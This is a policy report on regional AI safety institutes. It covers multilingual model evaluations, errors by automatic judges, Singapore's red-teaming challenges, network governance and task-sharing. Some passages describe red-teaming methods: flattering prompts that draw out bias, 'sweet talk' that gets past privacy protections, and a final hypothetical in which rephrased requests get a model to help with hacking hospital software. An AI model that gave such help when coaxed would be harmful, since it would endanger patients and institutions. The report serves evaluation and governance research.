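The judge most often went wrong when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. When asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test, one model explained what the test needed and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human scorer did not, because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

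Poor language skills can make a model look safe. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question. A later model that understands Telugu better might give a relevant but more harmful answer to the same question, so a good score in a language the model handles poorly doesn't show that later models will be safe.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools so that their actions had no real-world effects. One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. Only the higher-scoring model did better in English than in other languages.

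Scoring agents was also harder. One automatic judge's scores differed from people's on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another's on 23 to 41%. Both judges generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A small institute might be most tempted to rely on an automatic judge in these languages, because it has few people who can read them.

An agent could fail a task without doing anything dangerous. In some harmless tasks, it failed if it couldn't get its tools to work. This could happen because translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool. Some of the differences between languages may therefore reflect the translators' consistency rather than the models' safety.

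Developers have released several generations of models since these exercises, so the scores are a poor guide to the models people use at the end of 2026. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025. The exercises are still useful for their methods and the mistakes they uncovered.

### How errors can create a gap between languages

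Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 80 of 400 prompts in English, and to 80 of the same 400 prompts in a second language. Its true failure rate, p, is 20% in both. A judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. It will report a failure rate of:

p × s + (1 − p) × f

Small errors in scoring or translation can make the model look safer in either language, as these invented cases show.

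| What happens | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and scoring are perfect | 20% | 20% |
| The judge catches 90% of harmful answers in English but 50% in the second language | 18% | 10% |
| The judge catches 90% in both, but also flags 10% of safe answers in the second language | 18% | 26% |
| People score perfectly, but the translators soften 40 prompts | 20% | 28% |

A judge can realistically miss half of the harmful answers. When Japan's team checked 400 Japanese answers from one model, people found 81 unacceptable, but the judge had caught only 41 of them. The judge flagged no acceptable answers in that test, but Kenya's team found that it sometimes marked safe Kiswahili answers as unsafe.

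The softened prompts are like the example of the Malay word for "forge". The model answers all 40 because they sound innocent, and the scorers count all 40 as failures because they judge by the English original. The model also fails on 20% of the other 360 prompts, or 72, so it fails on 112 of the 400 in total, or 28%. If the scorers judged by the translated wording instead, they would accept the 40 answers and report a failure rate of 18%. The same translation mistake can therefore make the second language look either worse or better than English, depending on which wording the scorers use.

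People can correct for a judge's mistakes without reading every answer. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers, it passes 360 of the 400. Suppose people read a random 90 of those and find 10 harmful ones. They can then estimate that the judge missed about 40 in all, and adding the 40 it caught brings the failure rate back to 20%. This takes a few days' work from someone who reads the language well, which even a small ministry could probably arrange.

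### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

Translated prompts mostly test for harms that somebody thought of in English. In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, instead invited people from across Asia to a red-teaming challenge, in which participants try to make models misbehave. According to IMDA, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine countries, and more than 300 people took part online. They tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and SEA-LION, a model from Singapore, in English and in regional languages.

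The challenge tested models for bias. Before it began, experts from each country named the biases that mattered most there. India's experts added caste to the list and South Korea's added physical appearance, both of which foreign testers might well have left out. Participants then wrote prompts as ordinary users would. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were especially effective at eliciting bias.

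In the half-day event for the experts, participants collected 1,335 biased answers, 86.1% of them after a single prompt. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the biased answers and English prompts 30.6%. These are shares of all the biased answers, so they do not show that the models were more than twice as biased in regional languages. If participants wrote 70% of their prompts in regional languages, the rate of biased answers would be almost the same for both groups of prompts. IMDA says that participants' language skills affected the result.

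IMDA held a second challenge in January 2026, this time to test whether applications such as chatbots leak private data. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, and ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance sent observers, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that protections that work in English don't always work in regional languages. The change of subject is useful because it extends testing to finished products, but it also means the two challenges can't show whether models have become less biased.

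### Does this work need a regional body?

A shared institute would be a good place to test models in Kiswahili, since people speak it in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. But languages don't always follow the borders of regional organisations. In the multilingual exercise, Canada scored the answers in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu because it had native speakers on its team. No Indian institute took part, although Telugu is an Indian language.

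Canada's experience also shows that testers need to know local laws and customs as well as the language. Its team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything there. A Kiswahili test could have a similar problem if Kenya and Tanzania had different laws on what people may say about politicians.

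National teams and universities can do much of this work. Researchers at universities in Singapore and Abu Dhabi built a safety test for Singapore's "low-resource" languages, which have relatively little digital text and few tools (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025, *Toxicity Red-Teaming*). Australia used experts from its national science agency, a university and several smaller organisations for the multilingual exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In Africa, the research community Masakhane has tested models in 64 languages.

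The work also does not always need much computing power. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI or the methods for testing it. Sunbird AI in Uganda used only about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips for one study of speech recognition. A South African team with no outside funding used mainly its university's own machines to test how well models recognise the sentiment of a text.

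All twelve of these projects depended on grants, free credits from technology companies or other temporary support. When that support ends, nobody is there to repeat the tests on the next model. A regional institute with permanent staff could run the same tests after every major release, which would show whether a developer had fixed a fault or introduced a new one.

Sharing reviewers across a region could also make the scoring more reliable. Canada had only one person scoring Farsi and one scoring Telugu. South Korea had four reviewers, but they often disagreed with each other, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind. With a shared pool of Kiswahili speakers from three countries, two people could score each answer separately and a third could settle disagreements.

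Shared prompts would make results comparable, but countries should also be able to add their own. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda might agree on 300 common prompts and each write another 100 about local scams, laws or elections. They should keep some of these secret. The network published the prompts from its multilingual exercise, so developers can now train their models on them.

None of this requires a regional laboratory. Singapore's institute has already organised tests with partners on several continents, and ASEAN's network could coordinate a pool of scorers without testing models itself. A permanent regional team is most justified where several countries share a language and none can afford to keep testing in it. East Africa fits this better than Southeast Asia, where Singapore does much of the testing.

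### Who controls a shared test

Taking part in joint testing doesn't automatically give a country control over it. Kenya is the international network's only African member. Adan and colleagues describe Kenya's team as an AI safety institute with a multi-year mandate, although Segun and colleagues counted no dedicated institute in Africa in 2025. In the first multilingual exercise, Kenya scored and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the agent exercise, it also wrote ten new fraud tasks, on topics including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own system and provided the scoring tools.

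Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. They found none for Canada either, so poverty alone doesn't explain the arrangement. Both countries may have been happy to let others run the models. Still, it isn't clear that Kenya could repeat its fraud tasks on a new model without Singapore's help.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead the work on at least one kind of harm, and be free to publish its findings and reuse the tests. Regional institutes would need similar rules. Without such rules, an institute in Nairobi could easily treat Malawi or Burundi as a supplier of translations while its own staff decided what to test.

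### Local harms and severe risks

Money that regional institutes spend on testing models for scams and stereotypes cannot go to work on the risks of biological weapons or of models escaping human control. This is a serious objection to giving these institutes a broad programme, since a single severe accident could do more damage than years of biased answers. Britain set similar priorities in 2025 when it removed bias from its institute's remit.

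Many African researchers, including Segun and colleagues, fear that influential governments will neglect AI's social and economic effects. Segun and colleagues distinguish immediate risks such as these from remote and possibly catastrophic ones, and their examples have already occurred. In Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. OpenAI later banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments intended to influence Ghana's presidential election.

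An institute can test models both in regional languages and for dangerous capabilities, particularly since the two kinds of work need different people. Someone who scores Kiswahili answers about election rumours would not otherwise be testing whether a model can design a pathogen. But a large shared institute can do both more easily than the small national units its members might otherwise build. A language team of 20 would take up a tenth of a regional institute with 200 staff, but most of a national unit with 27.

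Members would still argue about how to divide the budget between the two programmes. A government embarrassed by research on election rumours might push to move the money to work on biological weapons risks. The founding agreement could guarantee each programme a minimum share, so that no government could easily close one by arguing that the other matters more.

The two programmes also overlap. To find out whether a model will help build a weapon when asked in Telugu, an institute needs someone who reads Telugu and someone who can tell whether the answer would work. Few institutes have both, and a regional one could train such people to work together. Language experts are less useful for testing whether an agent can break out of a secure computer system, so a regional institute could mostly use other laboratories' results for that.

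## Who speaks for a region in the international network

Kenya belongs to the international network and helped it test models, but had little control over how the tests ran. Most African and Southeast Asian countries, and all Latin American ones, do not belong to the network at all. A regional institute could take a seat on their behalf, though its members would first have to agree on what it should say.

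### From Seoul to a new name

In the network's founding document, the Seoul Statement of May 2024, the signatories promised to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety", as CSIS quotes it. The statement set no specific goals but listed things that members "may" do together, such as coordinating research and developing tests jointly. Germany and Italy signed it, but that September the American secretaries of state and commerce announced an initial membership that left both out and added Kenya. The two countries would take part only through the EU, according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a commentary from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

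The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They had no secretariat, so the British and American institutes did most of the organising. They also had no voting rules, so they acted by consensus or let each member opt in to a project. In a Microsoft-funded paper, CSIS urged the United States to lead the network. The Centre for Future Generations expected Britain to remain the leader because its institute had more money and had started earlier.

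After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year.

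The network's work has become narrower too. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, keeping results comparable and getting a model to perform as well as it can. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document and says the next ones will focus particularly on agents. A regional body can contribute to such guidance more easily because writing it takes engineers more than diplomats.

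### Ten members, 35 countries

The network still had its original ten members in July 2026: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because the EU represents 27 countries, including France, the ten members cover 35 countries.

Kenya is the network's only African member and Singapore its only Southeast Asian one, which leaves 54 of the African Union's 55 member states and ten of ASEAN's eleven without a seat. Neither Kenya nor Singapore represents its neighbours. France, by contrast, has its own seat and a share in the EU's. If Germany's new institute joined, the EU and its members would have three seats.

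The wider AI safety talks that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted in November 2026 were similarly uneven. Leaders from eight other countries took part, and Sierra Leone's was the only one from Africa, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

### What a regional seat would offer

Adan and colleagues think it could be wasteful for every country to create an institute just to join the network. They mention regional institutes as one way for many countries to take part without each creating its own.

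A regional seat also keeps the number of parties down. If the African Union and ASEAN each took a seat, while Kenya and Singapore kept theirs, the network would cover 99 countries with twelve members. If the 64 African Union and ASEAN countries without their own seats joined separately instead, the network would have 74 members, and any of them could hold up a document that needed consensus. The number of pairs that might want an information-sharing agreement would also rise, from 66 with twelve members to 2,701 with 74.

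Regional representation appeals to small countries because they might not be heard on their own. In September 2025, Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, spoke on AI governance at the United Nations for the EU and all its members (Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement on behalf of the European Union and its Member States*, 2025). Latvia has fewer than two million people, but other governments had more reason to listen because she was speaking for 27 countries.

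A regional institute could also sign agreements that its members can't sign alone. In July 2026 the Canadian and South Korean institutes agreed to exchange information on risks, methods and tests, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). The French and German institutes agreed to cooperate the same month, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. Laos has no institute that could make such an agreement, but a regional institute could make one on behalf of Laos and its neighbours.

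The current members might benefit too, since developing countries may notice risks that those members have missed. CSIS makes this point but worries that a larger network would lose its speed and common purpose, so it suggests asking new members to show a minimum level of expertise. Ten countries with two specialists each might meet that minimum only as a group.

### When the members disagree

The EU has more practice than any other region at taking a common position, but it didn't manage to in autumn 2026. On 22 September the Commission and Germany joined 20 other countries in calling for mandatory tests before release and raising the possibility of a new international body to check compliance. France did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Seven weeks later France issued its own declaration, the Paris Call. Finland and the Netherlands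 were the only other EU countries to sign it, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arab48 reports that no official EU representative was on the list of participants.

The two texts are compatible. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September call among the efforts it builds on, and Finland and the Netherlands signed both. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, which has no timetable or penalties. France may have preferred a text that companies would accept. Even so, a government outside Europe that wanted to know the EU's position on compulsory testing would have received different answers from Brussels and Paris. ASEAN and the African Union have much weaker means than the EU of holding their members to a common position.

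Seeking a common position can also make a region's contribution slow or vague. Suppose the network asks for comments within a month on what counts as a serious AI incident. ASEAN's delegate would need eleven governments to agree, which could weaken the answer just as it could weaken a common reporting form. Singapore could meanwhile send its own precise definition, and the network would probably use that.

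This objection is weaker for the network's technical work, because few governments have a position on how many attempts a model should get at a task. Members could let their delegate settle such questions alone, provided the delegate consults them on political ones, such as who may join the network or whether to publish a finding about a particular company.

The host state may also gain too much influence through informal contact with the institute's staff. An African institute in Nairobi would give Kenya, which already has its own seat, a good chance of influencing a second one. The institute could limit this at almost no cost by rotating the delegate's nationality, sending every draft to all members at the same time, and letting those that disagree attach a short statement.

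Large countries have another reason to hesitate. If each seat had one vote, 55 African states sharing one seat would together have the same vote as Australia. Malawi would lose little, because it is unlikely to get its own seat soon. Nigeria might hope to get one eventually, so it would want an assurance that it still could after joining the regional institute. France is a useful precedent because it has its own seat alongside the EU's.

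### Core, associate or observer

Adan and colleagues proposed dividing the network's members into three tiers, so that it could admit more countries without slowing down.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent national body | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries whose governments have only begun work on AI safety | Join working groups, use some shared resources and follow decisions without voting |
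| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Contribute to particular working groups or projects |

Core members would also have duties, such as hosting meetings and keeping shared material secure. The British and American institutes would probably hold permanent seats in a small secretariat, alongside one to three other core members in rotation. The associate tier could also include countries that do serious work but that core members don't fully trust. Adan and colleagues suggest it as one way to bring in China.

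The network doesn't appear to have adopted these tiers. Britain's role as coordinator is closer to another arrangement considered alongside them, in which one national institute houses the whole secretariat.

The proposal has no obvious place for a regional institute, because it reserves the top two tiers for countries and makes international organisations observers. If the network applied the criteria literally, an institute serving all of Africa would rank below a single country that had just begun to work on AI safety. The EU's full membership shows that the network can be more flexible.

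Assigning regional bodies to membership tiers by what they can do would make more sense. A shared laboratory with its own testers and secure computers could be a core member. The ASEAN AI Safety Network, which has no laboratory, would fit the associate tier. The African Hub in Cape Town could be an observer, since it does research but no group of governments has authorised it to speak for them.

### Does associate status give influence?

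Formally, associates would get mostly information. They would receive some of the shared resources and could watch the core members decide, but couldn't block a decision.

An associate would still receive information that is valuable to a new institute. Adan and colleagues list several things institutes can share at little risk, including testing software, definitions of incidents, views on which models to test and lessons from setting up an institute. Being denied access to unreleased models would matter little, because Adan and colleagues advise against giving the network that access, and developers would continue to deal with individual institutes. The main loss would be sensitive test results and methods, which governments might share only with close allies anyway.

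Associates could also have some influence through the working groups, where members would prepare much of the network's work before a vote. An associate that brought a tested method for scoring Kiswahili answers could easily affect the final text more than a core member that sent nobody. But an associate without engineers could only comment on others' drafts.

A vote doesn't guarantee influence either, as Kenya's limited role in the joint tests suggests. CSIS would go further and give a greater say to members that contribute more money, staff and expertise. This would favour rich countries, but it would also give poorer ones a reason to pool their resources, since a regional institute could contribute more than any of them could alone.

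A regional body without a laboratory should probably accept associate status if the network offers it, and send its best specialists to one or two working groups. It should also ask the network to set a date for reviewing that status. Otherwise the core members could benefit from its work for years without giving it a vote.

### Insurance against losing a partner

Countries without an institute depend heavily on what the British and American ones publish and on the help they offer. Both institutes' priorities changed in 2025 for domestic reasons, a year after the Centre for Future Generations warned that elections could change both countries' policies. In February 2026 NIST announced that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Every member advocates for its own interests to some extent, but this is still a reason for other countries not to rely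 on American help alone.

Britain doesn't seem to be withdrawing. According to Libnanews, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the British institute's expertise at the Paris talks and wants AI to be prominent when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. But a country that relies on the British institute for all its tests has no say if the institute stops running the ones that country needs.

A regional institute could protect its members against some of these losses. If a partner ended its training courses or stopped testing for a particular harm, regional staff could carry on with their own tasks and the testing software Britain has already released. But they could not replace a partner's access to unreleased models.

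The protection also depends on who funds the regional institute. If Britain does, as it partly does for the African Hub, a change in British policy could reduce the institute's budget just as British technical help ends.

### The risk of incompatible tests

Regional bodies could also divide AI testing into blocs. China is not in the network, and in July 2026 it hosted the signing of an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Pakistan became a founding member, according to *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (Geo News, 2026). Its foreign ministry presented WAICO as a way for developing countries to share in the benefits of AI. If some regional institutes took their methods from WAICO and others from the network, governments might no longer be able to compare the institutes' results.

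Two laboratories can test the same model and get very different results without either making a mistake. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 20%. A laboratory that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The first laboratory's government might approve the model for use in its ministries, while the second's might ban it.

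Testers can agree on details such as the number of attempts even when their governments disagree about regulation. CSIS compares shared definitions to a measuring stick on which each country can choose its own acceptable level of risk. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took a similar position after the Paris talks. According to Libnanews, she called for more exchange on assessing risks but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

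Whether regional institutes increase fragmentation depends on what they replace. A shared ASEAN method makes results easier to compare if members would otherwise develop eleven different ones, but harder if they would otherwise have used the network's guidance. A regional institute can keep its results comparable by running a common set of tests under the network's guidance, adding local tests and publishing the settings for both. It could do this even if some of its members also belonged to WAICO.

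The Commission and Germany similarly ask regional bodies, in the September call they signed, to work with governments on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and evaluations those countries can trust. The network can't provide this to most of Africa and Southeast Asia through Kenya and Singapore alone.

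## Dividing the work between regional and national institutes

A region with both a shared institute and national ones has to decide which does what. The EU's usual guide is subsidiarity, the principle that a task goes to the higher level only if the lower level can't do it well enough. Under the EU's founding treaty, the higher level might do better because of the scale or effects of the action.

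### Five tests for placing a task

Regional institutes are better suited to a task when most of its cost stays the same however many governments use the result, or when one country's carelessness can harm neighbours who have no say in its precautions. National institutes are better suited to work that requires secrets a government will share with very few people, or knowledge of one country's language, laws or infrastructure.

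The fifth test is legal force, which can favour either level. A task that may end in an order to a company should go to a body that the company has to obey. That body is the Commission for general-purpose models in the EU, and each national government in Southeast Asia.

These tests often conflict, and counting how many favour each side won't settle who should do a task. Legal force should come first, because a task shouldn't go to a body that can't carry it out. After that, it is often best to split the task. If the arguments are still balanced, the principle of subsidiarity leaves the work with national institutes. Adan and colleagues suggest a similar rule for the international network, which should prefer subjects on which several institutes together achieve more than the sum of their separate efforts.

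The table applies the tests to seven tasks. The ratings are judgements, and some would differ from region to region.

| Task | Fixed cost | Effects across borders | Secrecy | Local knowledge | Legal force | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating frontier models | High | High | High for some tests | Low | Only if a developer refuses access | Region, except for secret tests (disputed) |
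| Developing tests | High | Low | Some | Some | No | Region |
| Incident reporting | Some | High | Some | High | Yes, to make companies report | National bodies collect, region combines (disputed) |
| Standards | High | High | Low | Some | Yes, to make them binding | Region |
| Training | Some | Low | Low | Some | No | Region |
| Advice to government | Low | Low | High | High | No | National bodies |
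| Emergency response | Some | High | High | High | Yes | National bodies act, region coordinates (disputed) |

One careful evaluation of a frontier model can serve every member, so the regional institute should run the standard tests. France and Germany have set up their own institutes, so they evidently don't want to leave all the testing to the AI Office. A second opinion on a model is worth having, but a twentieth would add little. Tests that use classified material should stay with a national government or a small group that it trusts.

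The case for regional leadership is clearest in test development, because copying a test costs much less than building one. The AI Office has hired a consortium to develop tools for measuring models' hacking abilities and to assess models on request, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The consortium includes two consulting firms and LNE, a laboratory that also belongs to France's national institute and so now works at both levels.

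People harmed by an AI system will usually complain to a nearby authority in their own language. National bodies should therefore collect reports, and a regional body should combine them to find faults that several countries share. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, however, providers of high-risk systems that the EU's AI Office supervises report serious incidents directly to the Office, which informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. If the representative is in Ireland and the accident happens in Latvia, the rule ensures that Irish authorities are told, but not Latvian ones.

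Regional standards spare companies from meeting ten sets of requirements and make test results comparable. But Adan and colleagues would leave the decision about how much risk to accept out of the international network's work, because it depends more on values than on evidence. Elected politicians should make that decision, at whichever level the law is made.

Training is also more efficient to organise regionally, since preparing a course for 100 officials takes little more work than preparing it for ten. Advice to ministers should stay national because it depends on local systems and their weaknesses, as with the German waterworks.

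Emergency response is the hardest task to assign. An attack can cross borders within hours, but someone on site has to switch off the affected machines. According to Calea Europeană, in November 2026 Finland and Estonia asked for EU-level measures to deal with serious AI incidents, while Hungary wanted a network of national contact points for cases in which a provider loses control of a model. The two proposals are compatible if the contact points act and an EU team coordinates them, though governments might still disagree over whether that team could give orders.

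A network of contact points also needs a contact in each country. EU countries had until August 2025 to name a national authority to enforce the AI Act. More than a year later, six countries, including Hungary, had not chosen one, and another ten had made only provisional choices, according to the Armenian news site Mitk (2026).

### Four levels of engagement

After dividing the tasks, two institutes still have to decide how closely to work together on each. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of engagement between the AI Office and the British institute.

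In collaboration, staff from both institutes solve a problem as one team. For example, they could test a model that is already on the market. Collaboration suits urgent work, work that neither institute can do alone, and work that involves few secrets.

With coordination, each institute does its own work but adjusts it to fit the other's. The two might agree on who evaluates which systems. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the British institute could lead on new testing methods while the Office works out how to turn them into regulatory procedures.

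Communication means passing on information without expecting the other side to change what it does. Each institute could tell the other about incidents reported in its own jurisdiction. Since they may define an incident differently, a guide to the terms would help.

Separation means that an institute works alone. It might do this when testing an unreleased model for threats to national security. Working alone can also make sense when joint work would take more time than it saves, or when the regional and national institutes have different priorities.

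A single task can involve all four levels. For incident reporting, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a common register (collaboration), matching definitions (coordination), an exchange of reports (communication) and separate monitoring of very sensitive cases, such as break-ins at AI companies (separation). Two institutes therefore need to choose a level for each part of a task. If they agreed only to "work together on incidents", they would be postponing the difficult choices.

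The brief's main weakness is that the British institute was far ahead of the AI Office. By March 2025 the institute had evaluated 16 models and the Office none, so any joint testing had to wait until the Office had a technical team.

Thurnherr and colleagues offer the framework as a model for other regional arrangements, but it needs some adjustment for institutes inside the same region. The AI Office and AISI Deutschland need clearer rules on which confidential findings they exchange than the Office and the British institute do, because a German finding can lead the Commission to act against a company in Germany, while a British one has no formal role in EU enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the Commission's Henna Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, which could range from a mailing list to a joint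 laboratory.

### Specialising, and the risk of losing a partner

Institutes that coordinate well don't each have to cover every subject. *Safer together*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy site before the network's first meeting in November 2024, argues that some institutes could concentrate on responding to incidents and others on technical tests. If they shared what they learned, each could go deeper into its own subject, and they would compete less for the same few specialists. They could also recognise one another's evaluations, so a developer whose model passed a test in one country would not have to repeat it in another.

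The article also warns that relying too much on a partner in a critical area "could be highly costly", because a change of government or a diplomatic quarrel might end the cooperation. Events in autumn 2026 support this warning. France, then president of the G7, proposed a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States would not join the other six countries in a statement and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). An American official called the plan vaguely defined and worried about bureaucracy. The United States was not abandoning an existing commitment, but a country that had counted on its help with such tests would have had to keep waiting.

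A simple calculation shows how much a second partner helps. Suppose five institutes each cover one critical subject for the whole region, and each has an invented 5% chance of pulling out in a given year. The chance that the region loses at least one subject is:

1 − 0.95^5

This is about 23%. If two institutes cover each subject, the region loses a subject only when both leave, and the chance falls to:

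1 − (1 − 0.05^2)^5

This is about 1.2%. The region now needs ten specialist teams instead of five, still far fewer than the 50 it would need if each of ten countries covered all five subjects. The calculation assumes that the institutes leave independently. Two governments that quarrel with the region over the same issue might leave together, so the second institute should belong to a country with different political ties.

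No single government can withdraw a shared institute's staff, but the institute may still depend on outsiders. *Global Order and the New Regionalism* (Kahler, Henning and colleagues, 2016) describes regional funds that lend to members in a financial crisis. Some of these lend beyond a certain amount only if the International Monetary Fund (IMF) already has a programme in the country. Relying on the IMF's analysis is efficient, but a member that the IMF refuses can't get the larger loan. A regional AI institute that used only British tests would depend on Britain in a similar way.

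Kahler also warns that paying for regional bodies may make governments less willing to support global ones. If ASEAN's members sent fewer experts to the international network's projects in order to support a shared institute, they might lose some of what they had gained.

### How Europe shares the assessment of medicines

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has coordinated national experts since 1995. Companies must use its central procedure for certain kinds of new medicine, including those for cancer, HIV and diabetes, as EMA's *Introduction to the assessment of medicines in the European Union* explains. National authorities run the procedures for most generic medicines. Slides from EMA (2014) describe the agency as a partner of these authorities, not a replacement.

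The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has no senior assessors of its own, according to EUPATI's *Fulfilling medicines regulation during approval process in the EU*, a guide from a patient education programme. When a company applies to sell a new medicine, an EMA committee of national experts appoints two of its members, from different countries, to lead the assessment. Each works with a team mainly from their own national agency, and the two teams judge the evidence independently. At least one other committee member then reviews both reports, according to EUPATI's *Assessment, opinion and EC decision*. If the committee's opinion is favourable, the European Commission will usually authorise the medicine for every member state.

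The arrangement has lasted three decades and grown. EMA could draw on more than 2,500 experts in 2014 and more than 5,000 by 2025, according to its *Key figures in 2025*. National authorities have evidently remained willing to contribute people. But these numbers don't show whether the shared system makes better decisions than a good national agency would. Researchers could test that by comparing how often each approves a medicine that later proves unsafe, and how long patients wait for useful ones.

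A known weakness of the system is that an expert who has advised a company on how to study its medicine may later have to judge the results. EMA revised its rules on choosing lead assessors after court rulings and a recommendation from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies. It must now consider whether a candidate coordinated earlier advice on the product. AI institutes could easily face the same problem, because they often suggest safeguards to a developer whose model they will test again.

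AI differs from medicines in several ways that weaken the comparison. A company needs authorisation to sell a medicine, so it has to bring its evidence to the regulators, but an AI developer can release a model in the EU without authorisation. Medical regulators also have long-established methods, such as clinical trials, whereas AI testers still disagree about how to measure some dangers. An approved medicine normally keeps the same ingredients, but a developer may change a model every few weeks. EMA also coordinates more than 50 national authorities that already have assessors, while only a few EU countries have any AI testers to lend.

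The AI Act has a procedure a little closer to EMA's, which applies to some high-risk products that the AI Office supervises. If the law requires an outside assessment before such a product goes on sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment but entrusts the work to approved testing bodies, and the provider pays. The procedure does not cover the frontier models that AISIs mainly study.

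Other regions could still copy the idea of two independent teams. If the French and German institutes each tested the same model and a third country's experts compared their reports, the region would get a second opinion without 27 separate evaluations. The developer would have to give both teams access, and it might refuse unless the law required it.

### Africa CDC and national health institutes

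The African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, opened in January 2017. It works through five regional centres and helps countries set up and strengthen their own public health institutes, according to the US CDC's *Southern Africa Leads the Regional Approach to Public Health*. National bodies are supposed to notice and respond to an outbreak first. If they need help, the regional centre provides it, followed by the continental agency. APHF's *Strengthening regional collaboration* describes a laboratory network that lets countries share data and send samples across borders, so a country can get tests done even if it lacks the equipment.

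Africa CDC was useful before most of this system was in place. In 2018, its first full year, it sent experts to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and to outbreaks of cholera, chikungunya and Rift Valley fever in four other countries, according to KFF's *Africa CDC*. These missions show that a young continental agency can act quickly, but they don't show how many lives it saved or whether the countries would have managed without it.

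Building national institutes has taken longer. Africa CDC's *National Public Health Institutes in Africa*, a plan for 2025 to 2027, still aims to give every member state an institute with the legal powers, money and experts it needs. The five regional centres may not all work as intended either, since the Center for Global Development has argued for "functional" ones. Africa's existing economic communities had already shown that smaller groups of neighbouring countries could act together. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, for example, the West African community started a pooled fund.

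Africa CDC encourages countries to build their own public health institutes, so its record is relevant to the worry that a shared AI institute would give governments an excuse to do nothing at home. It has published a framework for creating national institutes and holds meetings to check on progress, including one for Central African countries in September 2024. After eight years, however, some countries still lacked a capable institute. An African AI institute could also encourage countries to build their own, but it should expect the work to take a decade or more.

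AI also differs from disease in ways that make the regional approach harder to use. A nurse can notice that patients have the same symptoms, and a local laboratory can take a sample. An AI model's dangerous ability may leave no trace until somebody uses it, and the model usually sits in a data centre abroad. The company that owns the model can also refuse to let scientists examine it, a power no company has over the Ebola virus. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization, but they have no comparable duty to report AI incidents to one another.

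### A dangerous ability in a model sold across the EU

Suppose AISI Deutschland is testing an American developer's chatbot. The chatbot and the model behind it have been on sale across the EU for three months. The testers find that a new way of phrasing requests gets the model to help a beginner break into software that hospitals in several EU countries use for patient records. Nobody has yet used the technique in an attack.

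The institute would tell the developer and the BSI first. The BSI can warn German hospitals the same day and contact its counterparts in other countries. The testers used a product that anyone can buy, so they are less likely to be bound by a confidentiality agreement than if the developer had given them an unreleased model. The developer may have no incident to report, because nobody has been harmed.

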